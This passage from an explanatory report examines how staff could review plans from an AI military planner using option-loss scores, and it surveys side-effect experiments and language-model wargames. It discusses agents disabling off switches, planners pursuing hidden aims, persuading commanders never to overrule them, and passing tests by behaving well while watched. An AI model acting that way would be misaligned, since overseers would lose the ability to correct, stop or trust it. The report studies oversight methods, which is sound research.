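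These objections convincingly show that neither 18 out of 24 nor 90 per cent is the probability that a real planner would resist shutdown. But Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that a wide range of AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and plan review relies on a much weaker claim. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A planner might be similarly restrained from drastic action, but a slight preference for its own freedom of action could still decide which of two equally effective plans it proposed.

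Researchers first made these arguments with little direct evidence from trained systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the empirical evidence for power-seeking weak and suggested that models at the time might not have been goal-directed enough to show it. AI agents have since exceeded their authorised scope, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but breaking the rules of one test is not evidence that an agent generally prefers to keep its options open.

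### Whether the planner's gain is the commander's loss

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Tarsney gives an example in which it does not. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and all are so deferential that anyone who asked for a topping would get it. Each friend has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not give way.

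The planner and the staff can share some military resources, such as a better map made by the planner. But they cannot both have the final say over where a battalion goes, and fuel, radio frequencies and time are also limited. A reviewer who wants to learn about the planner's aims should therefore look first at options that the planner could gain only by taking them from people.

The power to overrule the planner is one of these. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this power is a disadvantage to any capable agent that treats its goal as settled, even if the goal is human welfare, because somebody may use it to stop the agent from achieving that goal. Such an agent would have no reason to kill the people who could overrule it, but it might still benefit from making them less likely to do so. People could then keep the veto but never use it. This might happen under Plan B in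 the four-order example, where the commander could switch the planner off but would be afraid to. The planner-off score detects that kind of dependence, but it would not detect a planner that had persuaded the commander never to overrule it.

Clark acknowledges that, under certain conditions, the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, because being overruled then gives it useful information. He also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to predict behaviour. He discusses the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that agents with randomly selected desires are somewhat biased towards choices that leave more choices later, but are not more likely than not to promote their own survival.

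Commanders can also lose options to a planner that does not seek power. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues more generally that AI systems can take away people's agency without power-seeking goals. The brigade's course B is a simple case, because it followed from a reward that left out the later counter-attack. An incomplete reward and a hidden aim can therefore produce the same score. The commander has good reason to object in either case. If the reward was incomplete, the commander should state the mission more clearly, but if the planner has a hidden aim, everything else it has proposed is also in doubt.

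### Burning bridges on purpose

Good plans often close options deliberately. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), observing that the freedom to give way can be a weakness in bargaining. As an example with invented values, suppose a defender has a bridge behind it and an invader is deciding whether to attack.

| Outcome | Defender | Invader |
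|---|---|---|
| Invader stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Invader attacks, defender retreats | −10 | 10 |
| Invader attacks, defender fights | −20 | −5 |

While the bridge stands, a defender under attack will retreat, because retreating gives it −10 and fighting gives it −20. The invader expects this and attacks, so the defender gets −10. If the defender burns the bridge, it can only fight. The invader would then get −5 by attacking, so it stays away and the defender gets 0. The defender has gained 10 by destroying an option that it would have used.

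This counts as serious damage under the option-loss score. If withdrawal is one of four equally weighted orders and its attainability falls from 0.8 to 0, the score is at least 0.2, which is worse than plan B's planner-off score of 0.175. The score does not include any benefit from deterring the attack.

Burning the bridge is also a gamble. If it deters the invader with probability p, the defender's average result is −20 × (1 − p), which is better than −10 only if p is above 0.5. Deterrence fails if the invader does not learn that the bridge is gone before attacking, and the defender then gets −20 instead of −10. If the planner justifies the demolition as a commitment, the plan should therefore include a way for the enemy to find out in time, and a secret demolition needs some other justification. The staff can check for this without understanding the rest of the plan.

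Surprise, tempo and massing forces also reduce a commander's options. A raiding force that keeps radio silence is harder to detect, but its commander cannot be sure that an order to turn back has arrived. An armoured column that advances faster than the enemy can react may outrun its fuel trucks and be unable to change direction for a day or two. A corps that concentrates its battalions for one attack has fewer left to respond elsewhere. Because gaining these advantages means giving up options, a reviewer who treated every high score as suspicious would object to many of the best plans.

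### Comparing a plan with its rivals

A better approach is to compare the plan with others that would achieve the mission about as well, and to question only the additional loss:

excess loss = score of the plan − lowest score among comparable rivals

Suppose the headquarters decides in advance that a rival plan counts as comparable if its chance of success is at most 0.05 below that of the planner's proposal. The figures are again invented.

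| Plan | Chance of mission success | Option-loss score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposal | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Staff plan 1 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Staff plan 2 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Staff plan 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Staff plan 3 keeps the most options but is much less likely to succeed, so it is not a fair comparison. The best comparable rival is staff plan 2, which gives an excess loss of 0.30 − 0.12, or 0.18. With a margin of 0.03, only staff plan 1 would be comparable, and the excess loss would be 0.05. The headquarters should therefore fix the margin before it sees any scores. It should also score all plans against the same baseline.

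Measuring excess loss deals with Schelling's case. If every plan that deters the invader burns the bridge, burning it adds nothing to the excess loss. If the planner's version also dismantles the staff's radio network and a rival version does not, only the loss of the radio network counts as excess.

The comparison also makes it easier to learn about the planner's aims. A planner that needs approval cannot stray far from what the mission requires. It can most safely pursue a hidden aim through choices that make little difference to the mission, such as which of several adequate radio networks to use. Excess loss measures how much those choices reduce the commander's options.

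The method fails when no human-made plan is comparable to the planner's. If staff plan 3 were the only alternative, there would be no excess loss to calculate. The commander would know that the proposal closes many options, but not whether the mission requires closing them. This is most likely when the planner is far better than the staff, which is also when its plans are most valuable and hardest to check.

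The staff could restore the lost options one at a time, for example by leaving the radio network intact, and use a wargame to test whether the planner's proposal still works. This takes less skill than inventing a rival plan, but officers who do not understand the proposal may not recognise which parts are essential. Asking the planner for a version that closes fewer options is easier still, but a planner with a hidden aim could offer a deliberately weak version to make the original look necessary. A second planner from a different developer might supply a better rival, unless its training gave it the same fault.

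The opposite error is also possible. If officers overrate their own plan's chance of success, it will wrongly seem comparable to the planner's, and a sound proposal will show an excess loss.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if hidden aims were rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans serve hidden aims and the other 980 are sound. Suppose also that the test flags 80 per cent of the plans with hidden aims, and that it flags 30 per cent of the sound plans if reviewers use the raw score, or 5 per cent if they use excess loss.

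| | Raw score | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged plans that serve hidden aims | 16 | 16 |
| Flagged plans that are sound | 294 | 49 |
| Chance that a flagged plan serves a hidden aim | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that an unflagged plan serves a hidden aim | 0.6% | 0.4% |

With the raw score, officers would investigate 310 plans to find 16 that serve a hidden aim. They would clear about 19 of every 20 plans they investigated, and might soon do so out of habit. With excess loss, they would investigate 65 plans, and about one in four would serve a hidden aim. Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching more hidden aims. Even if the raw score caught all 20 plans that serve a hidden aim, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the plans flagged.

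A stricter test may also miss more plans that serve hidden aims. If excess loss flagged only 40 per cent of these plans, because the others closed no more options than rival plans did, a flagged plan would have a 14 per cent chance of serving a hidden aim.

The calculation treats each plan separately, but a planner's hidden aim may affect many of its plans. Suppose instead that there is a 2 per cent chance that a planner has a hidden aim that affects everything it proposes. If the first two of its plans to undergo the excess-loss test both fail, the chance rises to about 84 per cent, assuming that false alarms are independent. With the raw score, it would rise to only 13 per cent. The assumption may well be wrong. In a campaign where good plans depend on speed, a sound planner could fail the raw-score test every week for that reason alone. Two flags from very different situations are therefore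 better evidence than two from the same week.

In the example, the test misses four of the 20 plans that serve hidden aims. A score can miss a loss if the planner supplied the forecasts, including the baseline, or if the affected order is not on the list. It can also miss one if an option exists only on paper, such as a veto that nobody dares to use. These faults are likely to affect many plans at once, so a planner that benefits from one may pass every time, even if the average detection rate is high.

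Tests before deployment may not reveal the true rate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an AI system with misaligned goals would behave as people prefer while it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Staff could measure the 80 per cent by planting faulty plans in an exercise, but this would show only how well the test catches faults people thought to plant, not how well it would catch a planner that knew about the test.

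### What a high or low score justifies

A large excess loss justifies withholding approval, if there is time, and asking for a version that keeps the lost options. If none is available, an officer should explain, without the planner's help, why the mission requires the loss. Whoever has authority over the lost option should then decide, which means the government if the plan makes a ceasefire harder. A one-in-four chance of a hidden aim justifies a closer look at the planner's other proposals, but it is too low to conclude that the planner has one. If its proposals for unrelated situations repeatedly weaken the same thing, such as the staff's ability to communicate without the planner, the commander should stop using the planner until somebody has investigated.

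If a plan has a high raw score but no comparable rival, the score shows only how serious a mistake would be, not that the planner has a hidden aim. The commander may still reasonably want stronger evidence that the plan will work before accepting that risk.

A low score suggests that the commander could still change course if the plan went wrong, as long as the estimates are right and the list includes the orders that matter. It does not justify skipping legal review or giving the planner more authority, because a planner with a hidden aim may not yet need to remove any of the commander's options. If that aim becomes clear later, the commander will still be able to stop the planner, provided the planner-off score was also low.

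## Experiments with software agents

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested whether a software agent does less damage when it loses points for closing off options. Most of the tests used *gridworlds*, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each map gave the agent at least one chance to do something its designers would not want. These tests are still the most direct evidence on how the baseline and the deviation measure affect behaviour.

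In these early experiments, the penalty was part of the agent's own objective. A military staff would instead apply the score to proposals from a planner whose objective the staff cannot inspect. Good results in a gridworld are evidence that the measures can distinguish careful actions from careless ones, but they are much weaker evidence that the measures would work on a planner trying to get a bad plan past its reviewers.

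### Nine penalties in three small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues used three worlds, each of which tests for one kind of mistake. They designed the Sushi and Vase worlds and took the Box world from an existing set of safety tests. The Sushi world is the restaurant described earlier, where the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In the Vase world, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. It could then put the vase back during the rest of the 20-step episode. In the Box world, a box blocks the route to the goal. The agent gets there fastest by pushing the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterwards.

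The researchers tested every pairing of three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) with three deviation measures (unreachability, relative reachability and the change in attainable utility that AUP uses). Each agent trained for 9,000 episodes with progressively fewer random moves, then for 1,000 with none. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them from 0 (making the mistake) to 1 (the best possible behaviour). The table lists the worlds in which each pairing failed when later outcomes counted slightly less than earlier ones.

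| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase | None |

Nearly all the failures scored 0. The exception was a version of attainable utility that counted only losses. It sometimes avoided the mistake in the Vase world, probably because its learning had not converged.

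An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world, and the wrong penalty made behaviour much worse. With a relative reachability penalty measured against the starting state, the agent in the Sushi world took the dish away from the customer. With the penalty measured against inaction, the agent in the Vase world rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. An army that trained a planner on a badly designed option-loss score might likewise get a worse planner than it would with no score.

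Some of the passes are weak evidence that a penalty works. Unreachability passed the Sushi test with the starting state as its baseline only because the agent could never return to that state. The penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did, so the agent behaved as if there were no penalty. In the Box world, likewise, pushing the box in either direction leaves the agent on the other side of it and unable to restore the starting position, so wedging the box in the corner drew no larger a penalty than moving it to the right.

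The researchers also chose the weight of each penalty using knowledge a commander would not have. For every penalty in every world, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They calculated performance from the designers' true preferences, which they hid from the agent. The scores therefore show how well each penalty performs at its best setting. A staff reviewing a campaign has no such measure for deciding how heavily to weigh a lost line of retreat against a better chance of winning.

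In a fourth test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when these measures counted only losses, but left it alone when they also counted gains. The option-loss score also counts only losses, so it would detect a disabled switch only if the list of orders included "shut down the planner".

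### Removing one part of AUP at a time

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five worlds. In *Options*, the agent had to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner, and in *Damage* it had to avoid bumping into a pacing person. *Correction* contained an off switch that would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. *Offset* was a version of the vase rescue. In *Interference*, a pallet was moving towards a person, and the agent was supposed to leave the pallet alone.

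The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points from its performance score, but the agent did not see this penalty. An agent that reached the goal by wedging the crate in the corner therefore scored −1. In *Correction*, the agent could not both reach the goal and leave the switch alone, so the best outcome was to give up the reward.

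Each trial used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, none of which specified what counted as a side effect. When Turner and colleagues varied the number, five were enough. They take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to pursue others. If those abilities were unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

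They then changed AUP's design choices to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Difference from full AUP | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | – | None |
| Model-free AUP | Learns from experience, without simulating the future | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the start of the episode | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Offset |
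| Decrease AUP | Counts only losses | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Uses states as goals, the inaction baseline and only losses | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | No AUP | Options, Damage, Correction |

All six versions with a penalty passed *Options* and *Damage*, so penalising lost abilities worked for plain physical damage regardless of the penalty's details. They did much worse in the other three worlds. Four of the six failed *Correction*, the world that matters most for keeping an agent under control.

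The model-free version of AUP failed the test because it compares outcomes only one step ahead, which misses most of the effect of disabling the switch. Raising the penalty weight λ above 1 made the agent leave the switch alone, but it then never finished its task in any world where finishing ended the episode. Full AUP passed by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. An army has no such model, and errors in its wargames could hide this kind of delayed loss.

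The two research teams got opposite results for starting-state AUP. The agent disabled the switch in Turner and colleagues' test, but Krakovna and colleagues found that, in the same world, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline. The penalty's weight may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and found that the agent behaved well only at weights above 1, while Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight and allowed values up to 300. If so, a penalty can pass or fail the most important test depending on a weight that somebody has to choose in advance.

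The poor result for relative reachability is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Turner and colleagues tested it with the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and either choice alone was enough to make AUP fail a world. They expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds with the better choices, but they didn't run that test. The results therefore support particular baselines and counting rules more than they support measuring goals instead of states.

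They suggest choosing λ by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. The same approach would suit a planner, since early proposals that are too timid do less harm than ones that are too bold.

### From dozens of states to billions

Exact calculations became impossible in worlds only slightly more complex than these. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by a team that included several of the relative reachability researchers, tested agents that had to collect coins from behind boxes. An agent with no penalty pushed a box into an irrecoverable position for every coin, causing two side effects per episode with two coins and three with three. The paper's method rewards an agent for staying able to do later tasks. An exact version of it caused no side effects with two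 coins, but ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins.

A small neural network could estimate the same reward, but less reliably. Using these estimates, the agent caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two coins and 1.04 with three. In the Sushi world, it interfered with the dish in 5 per cent of episodes when it ignored tasks that would have become impossible even if it had done nothing, and in 64 per cent when it counted them.

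The paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start of the episode, because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. But in the earlier experiments, comparing with inaction from the start made agents put the vase back. None of the worlds in the 2020 paper tested for that mistake, so its good results do not show which baseline is better.

The most ambitious test of AUP used SafeLife, a computer game that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley designed for research on side effects. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. The game extends Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks among the cells and earns points for jobs such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red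 ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, and can disturb them just by walking too close.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) lists how its environments differed from the gridworlds. They had billions of possible states instead of dozens, and randomly generated maps instead of a handful fixed by the designers. Chance affected what happened, and each level offered many opportunities for damage, which could spread over time. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed if the agent had never acted.

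The agent needed only one auxiliary goal, which nobody designed. It first wandered at random and recorded 100,000 images of the game. A neural network learned to compress each image into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make this number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this meaningless goal. In the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learned its real task while being penalized for changes in its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal.

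The comparison is with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Job | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

AUP reduced damage in all four jobs, by between a quarter and nearly three-quarters. The job with random yellow cells is the most relevant to plan review, because the world kept changing by itself. With a simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, the agent in that job wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. In two of the worlds where only the agent's actions changed anything, the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward. Counting changes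 in such worlds comes close to measuring the damage directly.

The 111 per cent figure is weak evidence that keeping options open makes an agent better at its job. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, so the agent found good behaviour sooner. They also note that an agent that had already found the best possible behaviour might lose reward by avoiding side effects.

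The SafeLife agent caused more side effects with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the researchers because the gridworlds had suggested the opposite. This is a reason not to assume that a longer list of orders always gives a better score, particularly if the staff estimates the extra entries badly. It doesn't show that a staff should list only one order, because a list of orders is very different from a set of random numbers that an agent has to learn about. The weight λ also affected the results. The agent became more cautious when λ was raised from the standard 0.1 to 0.5, and it stopped moving at still higher values.

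In the main comparison, the agents faced the same eight levels in training and testing. In further runs with a new level every episode, AUP still caused less damage than training without a penalty, although damage tended to rise with the number of levels. In a later web post, also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner argues that rewards shape an AI system's internal workings during training, and he rejects the common idea that they "incentivize" the system. On that view, the SafeLife agent may have learned habits that spare green cells without a general aim of preserving options. A planner that learned its caution in simulated campaigns might be cautious only in situations that resemble them.

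### Helping one person at another's expense

In the gridworld and SafeLife tests, the penalties measured what the agent itself could still do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first published in 2025) measures what happens to a person the agent is not trying to help. Its worlds are five-by-five grids with an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander, who walk to goals that keep reappearing in new places. The assistant can move the boxes that block their way.

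The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, meaning the user's influence over their own position three steps later, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

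| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the differences between the two kinds of training could be due to chance, but in the last two they are far too large to be. The researchers suggest that an assistant focused on one inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. An assistant trained on empowerment already expects the bystander to move about, so it gains less by freezing anyone.

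The assistants took away the bystander's options in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on it. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because the user never needed to go there. This last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline was an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, rather than an assistant that did nothing.

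One experiment tested whether training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment would help the bystander. It used 110 layouts of a related task, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Training on the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward fell significantly, while the bystander's rose.

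This means that a planner serving one headquarters in a coalition could damage an ally's position without any hostile aim. Among the software agents, the damage came from competition for space, and an army and its allies compete for bridges, ports and radio frequencies in much the same way. Adding the ally's options to the planner's objective might prevent only part of the damage and would leave the planner's own commander worse off, which that commander's government might well refuse to accept.

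A sum also requires someone to decide how much each partner's options should count. The researchers weighted the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to put first. For two commanders of the same army, a higher headquarters could set the weights. Sovereign allies have no shared headquarters with that authority, so it would be better to give each ally a separate option-loss score and let them negotiate over the losses. Each ally would also have to supply its own list of options, because the joint method needs to know what the other party can do. Allies might not tell a shared planner everything their forces can do or everything their governments forbid.

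The bystander in these tests chose routes by a fixed rule and never adapted to the assistant. A real ally that kept finding its roads full would complain, move its supplies elsewhere or leave the coalition. Some of those responses would reduce the damage, but leaving the coalition would make it much worse.

### Adjusting the penalty after each failure

The earlier experiments left two practical problems unsolved. AUP needs estimates of how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, and someone has to choose λ. Overman and Bayati replaced the estimates with scores from weaker AI models and let the system adjust λ as it went along.

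For each possible action, the stronger system gives a score for usefulness. Several reviewing models then score the same action and the default action, and the penalty adds up the differences between the two. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. Once it learns whether the choice did harm, it updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η · (harm − target)

Harm is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe choice, and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10 per cent, a failure raises λ by 0.09 and a safe choice lowers it by 0.01. One failure therefore offsets nine safe choices, and λ settles only if about one choice in ten fails.

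Overman and Bayati tested this on text-based adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five reviewers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each looked for one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The results for the first game are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Ethical violations | Game reward |
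|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 10 per cent target, the method halved the violations and reduced the reward from 54.0 to 49.0. The reported margins on those two rewards are 7 or 8 points each, so the true reduction may be smaller or larger. The reduction was much clearer in a second game, where reward fell by 24 per cent, from 435.0 to 332.2, and violations fell from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent. In an adversarial coding trial, the method also kept the rate of deliberately planted flaws fairly close to the chosen targets.

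The AI model that played the game also identified the violations, in separate calls that used the game researchers' categories. If the model failed to recognize some kinds of betrayal, that could have affected both its play and the count of violations. A military version would need people, or at least a different system, to identify the violations.

Adjusting λ helps most when the level of danger keeps changing. In a further gridworld test, an agent crossed a landscape where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and each step onto a square occupied by an animal counted as a violation. An agent using AUP with a fixed weight stood still for up to 33 consecutive steps in winter, when there was little to harm. The agent with an adjustable weight earned 70 points and the fixed-weight agent 62, at almost the same violation rates (about 22.9 and 22.5 per cent respectively). A military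 campaign also has quiet and dangerous periods, and a weight that suits one may be wrong for the other.

This approach is attractive for plan review because staff officers could act as the reviewers. Each could judge one later order, such as withdrawal or a ceasefire, without anyone having to calculate values for every possible state of a war. But the reviewers in the text games judged ethics, not what the player could still do afterwards. The results show that weak reviewers can restrain a stronger system, but not whether they can recognise when options have been lost.

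Overman and Bayati say that their method controls a long-run rate and suits extremely rare catastrophes less well, so they recommend monitoring individual actions too. This limit would be serious for an army, because a campaign may contain only ten plans large enough to lose a war. Suppose λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.09 with each failure, and the system always chooses the default once λ reaches 0.6. The system could then fail seven times in a row before becoming that cautious. The proven ceiling on its failure rate would be 10 per cent plus 7 divided by the number of decisions, which is 10.7 per cent after 1,000 decisions, 17 per cent after 100, and 80 per cent after ten.

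The rule also becomes less strict after a run of safe choices. Fifty in a row lower λ by 0.5, so the planner would face a much weaker check on its fifty-first decision. A later failure would raise λ again, and the long-run rate would still be correct. This is reasonable for thousands of minor decisions about convoys and repairs, where one mistake does little harm, but it is a poor way to guard against the loss of an army.

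### What the test worlds leave out

None of these worlds contains an enemy that studies the agent and tries to defeat it. The conveyor belts, the pacing person and the randomly appearing yellow cells behave the same way whatever the agent is trying to do. The coding trial included a system instructed to cause harm, but that was the system under review, and no outside opponent reacted to its plans. *SafeLife 1.0* discusses future competitive play between agents, but the AUP tests in that game used only one agent.

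An enemy could exploit the planner's caution. If it knew that the planner faced a heavy penalty for destroying bridges, it could attack across them with more confidence that they would still be standing. Nothing in the gridworlds, such as the conveyor belt, could learn an agent's habits and adapt to them. The experiments therefore cannot show how much a side loses by protecting its options when its opponent expects it to, or whether the penalty would need to be less predictable.

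The worlds are also very small. The bystander tests had 25 squares, and with just three coins, future tasks could no longer be calculated exactly. SafeLife is far larger, but the twenty military units in the earlier example have about a hundred billion times as many arrangements as a game with a billion states. Size might matter less if a short list of orders captured most of what commanders need, and the success of a single random goal in SafeLife is mildly encouraging. But the green cells in SafeLife represented everything the designers wanted to protect, whereas a campaign has many different things to protect, some of which conflict.

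In these experiments, the researchers could see every failure and start again. Krakovna and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each agent, and the SafeLife agents trained for millions of steps. If a crate ended up in the corner, it was back in place for the next episode. Overman and Bayati's method also depends on learning about failures, and they prove that it can tolerate somewhat late or noisy feedback. Lost options in war are often harder to notice. If a plan makes withdrawal impossible and nobody orders a withdrawal, the campaign may end without anyone discovering the loss. The system would record a safe choice and lower λ, which would weaken the check on the next plan only because nobody had tried to withdraw.

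## Wargames and staff trials with language models

Wargames include an opponent, which the gridworlds lacked. Several research teams have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of countries in a simulated crisis and recorded what they chose. Armed forces have separately tried AI tools in planning staffs. These studies show how language models treat orders to withdraw or stop fighting, and what sort of drafts reviewers would have to check, but none measured what a commander could still do after a plan had run.

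### Eight concessions that no model chose

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

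The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only the descriptions.

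At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. In the simulation, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being raised one to three rungs by accident. GPT-5.2 once chose a final warning and once a campaign of tactical strikes, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Because the final warning is just one rung below all-out war, any accident at that rung starts one. A reviewer would want to know that ordering the final warning carried at least a 5 per cent chance of ending every other option.

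Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Nine games could run for 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other parts of the briefing may have caused some of the change. One deadline briefing, for example, warned that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Even so, trials should include deadlines, because a planner that shows restraint without one might not do so with a day left to decide.

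Across roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them chose was the return to the start line, which they picked 45 times. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The unused actions matter for option loss because they include several withdrawals and a ceasefire proposal, which closely match two of the four orders in the corps example. A planner that never chooses to withdraw has little reason to keep the roads to the rear open. Nobody has tested whether this habit affects the plans it writes, but if it does, those plans might use up the means of withdrawal even if the planner has no hidden aim.

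The rules of the game may explain the missing concessions better than any trait of the models. After each turn, the side with the higher action value gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. Against a full-scale conventional assault (80), returning to the start line (0) left a gap of 80, and proposing a ceasefire (−15) left a gap of 95. Conceding therefore lost more ground, and a side that lost enough ground lost the game. The briefings also discouraged concessions, and one told leaders that they would lose their allies if they backed down. Payne calls the result "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training or concern for reputation may explain it. Those explanations would be more convincing if the models had also refused to concede in a game that sometimes rewarded it.

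The games did not test any option-loss score, because they had no way to record a lost option. The same 30 actions were available on every turn, so a side that had fired nuclear weapons on five turns could still propose a ceasefire on the sixth. Nobody estimated whether that proposal would have stopped the fighting, which is what attainability measures. The model also played the leader, so no commander reviewed a plan.

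Payne has published the code, so other researchers could add a measure of how attainable a ceasefire is at a given point. They could stop a game at a chosen turn, replace one player with a model told to obtain a ceasefire within three turns, and replay the game from there many times. The measure would be the share of replays in which both sides stopped fighting. Comparing the shares after two different actions would show how much more one action had reduced the chance of a ceasefire than the other. Under the present rules, the share might be close to zero throughout, so the researchers would probably have to change how the game awards territory first.

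### How much depends on the set-up

Earlier models also escalated in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. One model at a time controlled eight countries during a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 kinds of action. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, were prone to sudden escalation. None de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

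Elbaum and Panter repeated one of its scenarios with a small model from the French company Mistral, to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. Actions scored from −2 for a peace initiative to 60 for a nuclear strike, and the average was 6.37 with the original settings. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average to 3.33. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average to 2.76, a fall of 57 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the average by only 8 per cent.

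Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model and ten runs per setting, particularly as they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that did nothing would have scored very well. The result does suggest that a headquarters could take the easy step of instructing the planner to work out how the force could withdraw or stop before it writes the plan. This might correct a careless planner, but one with a hidden aim could describe these options and then ignore them.

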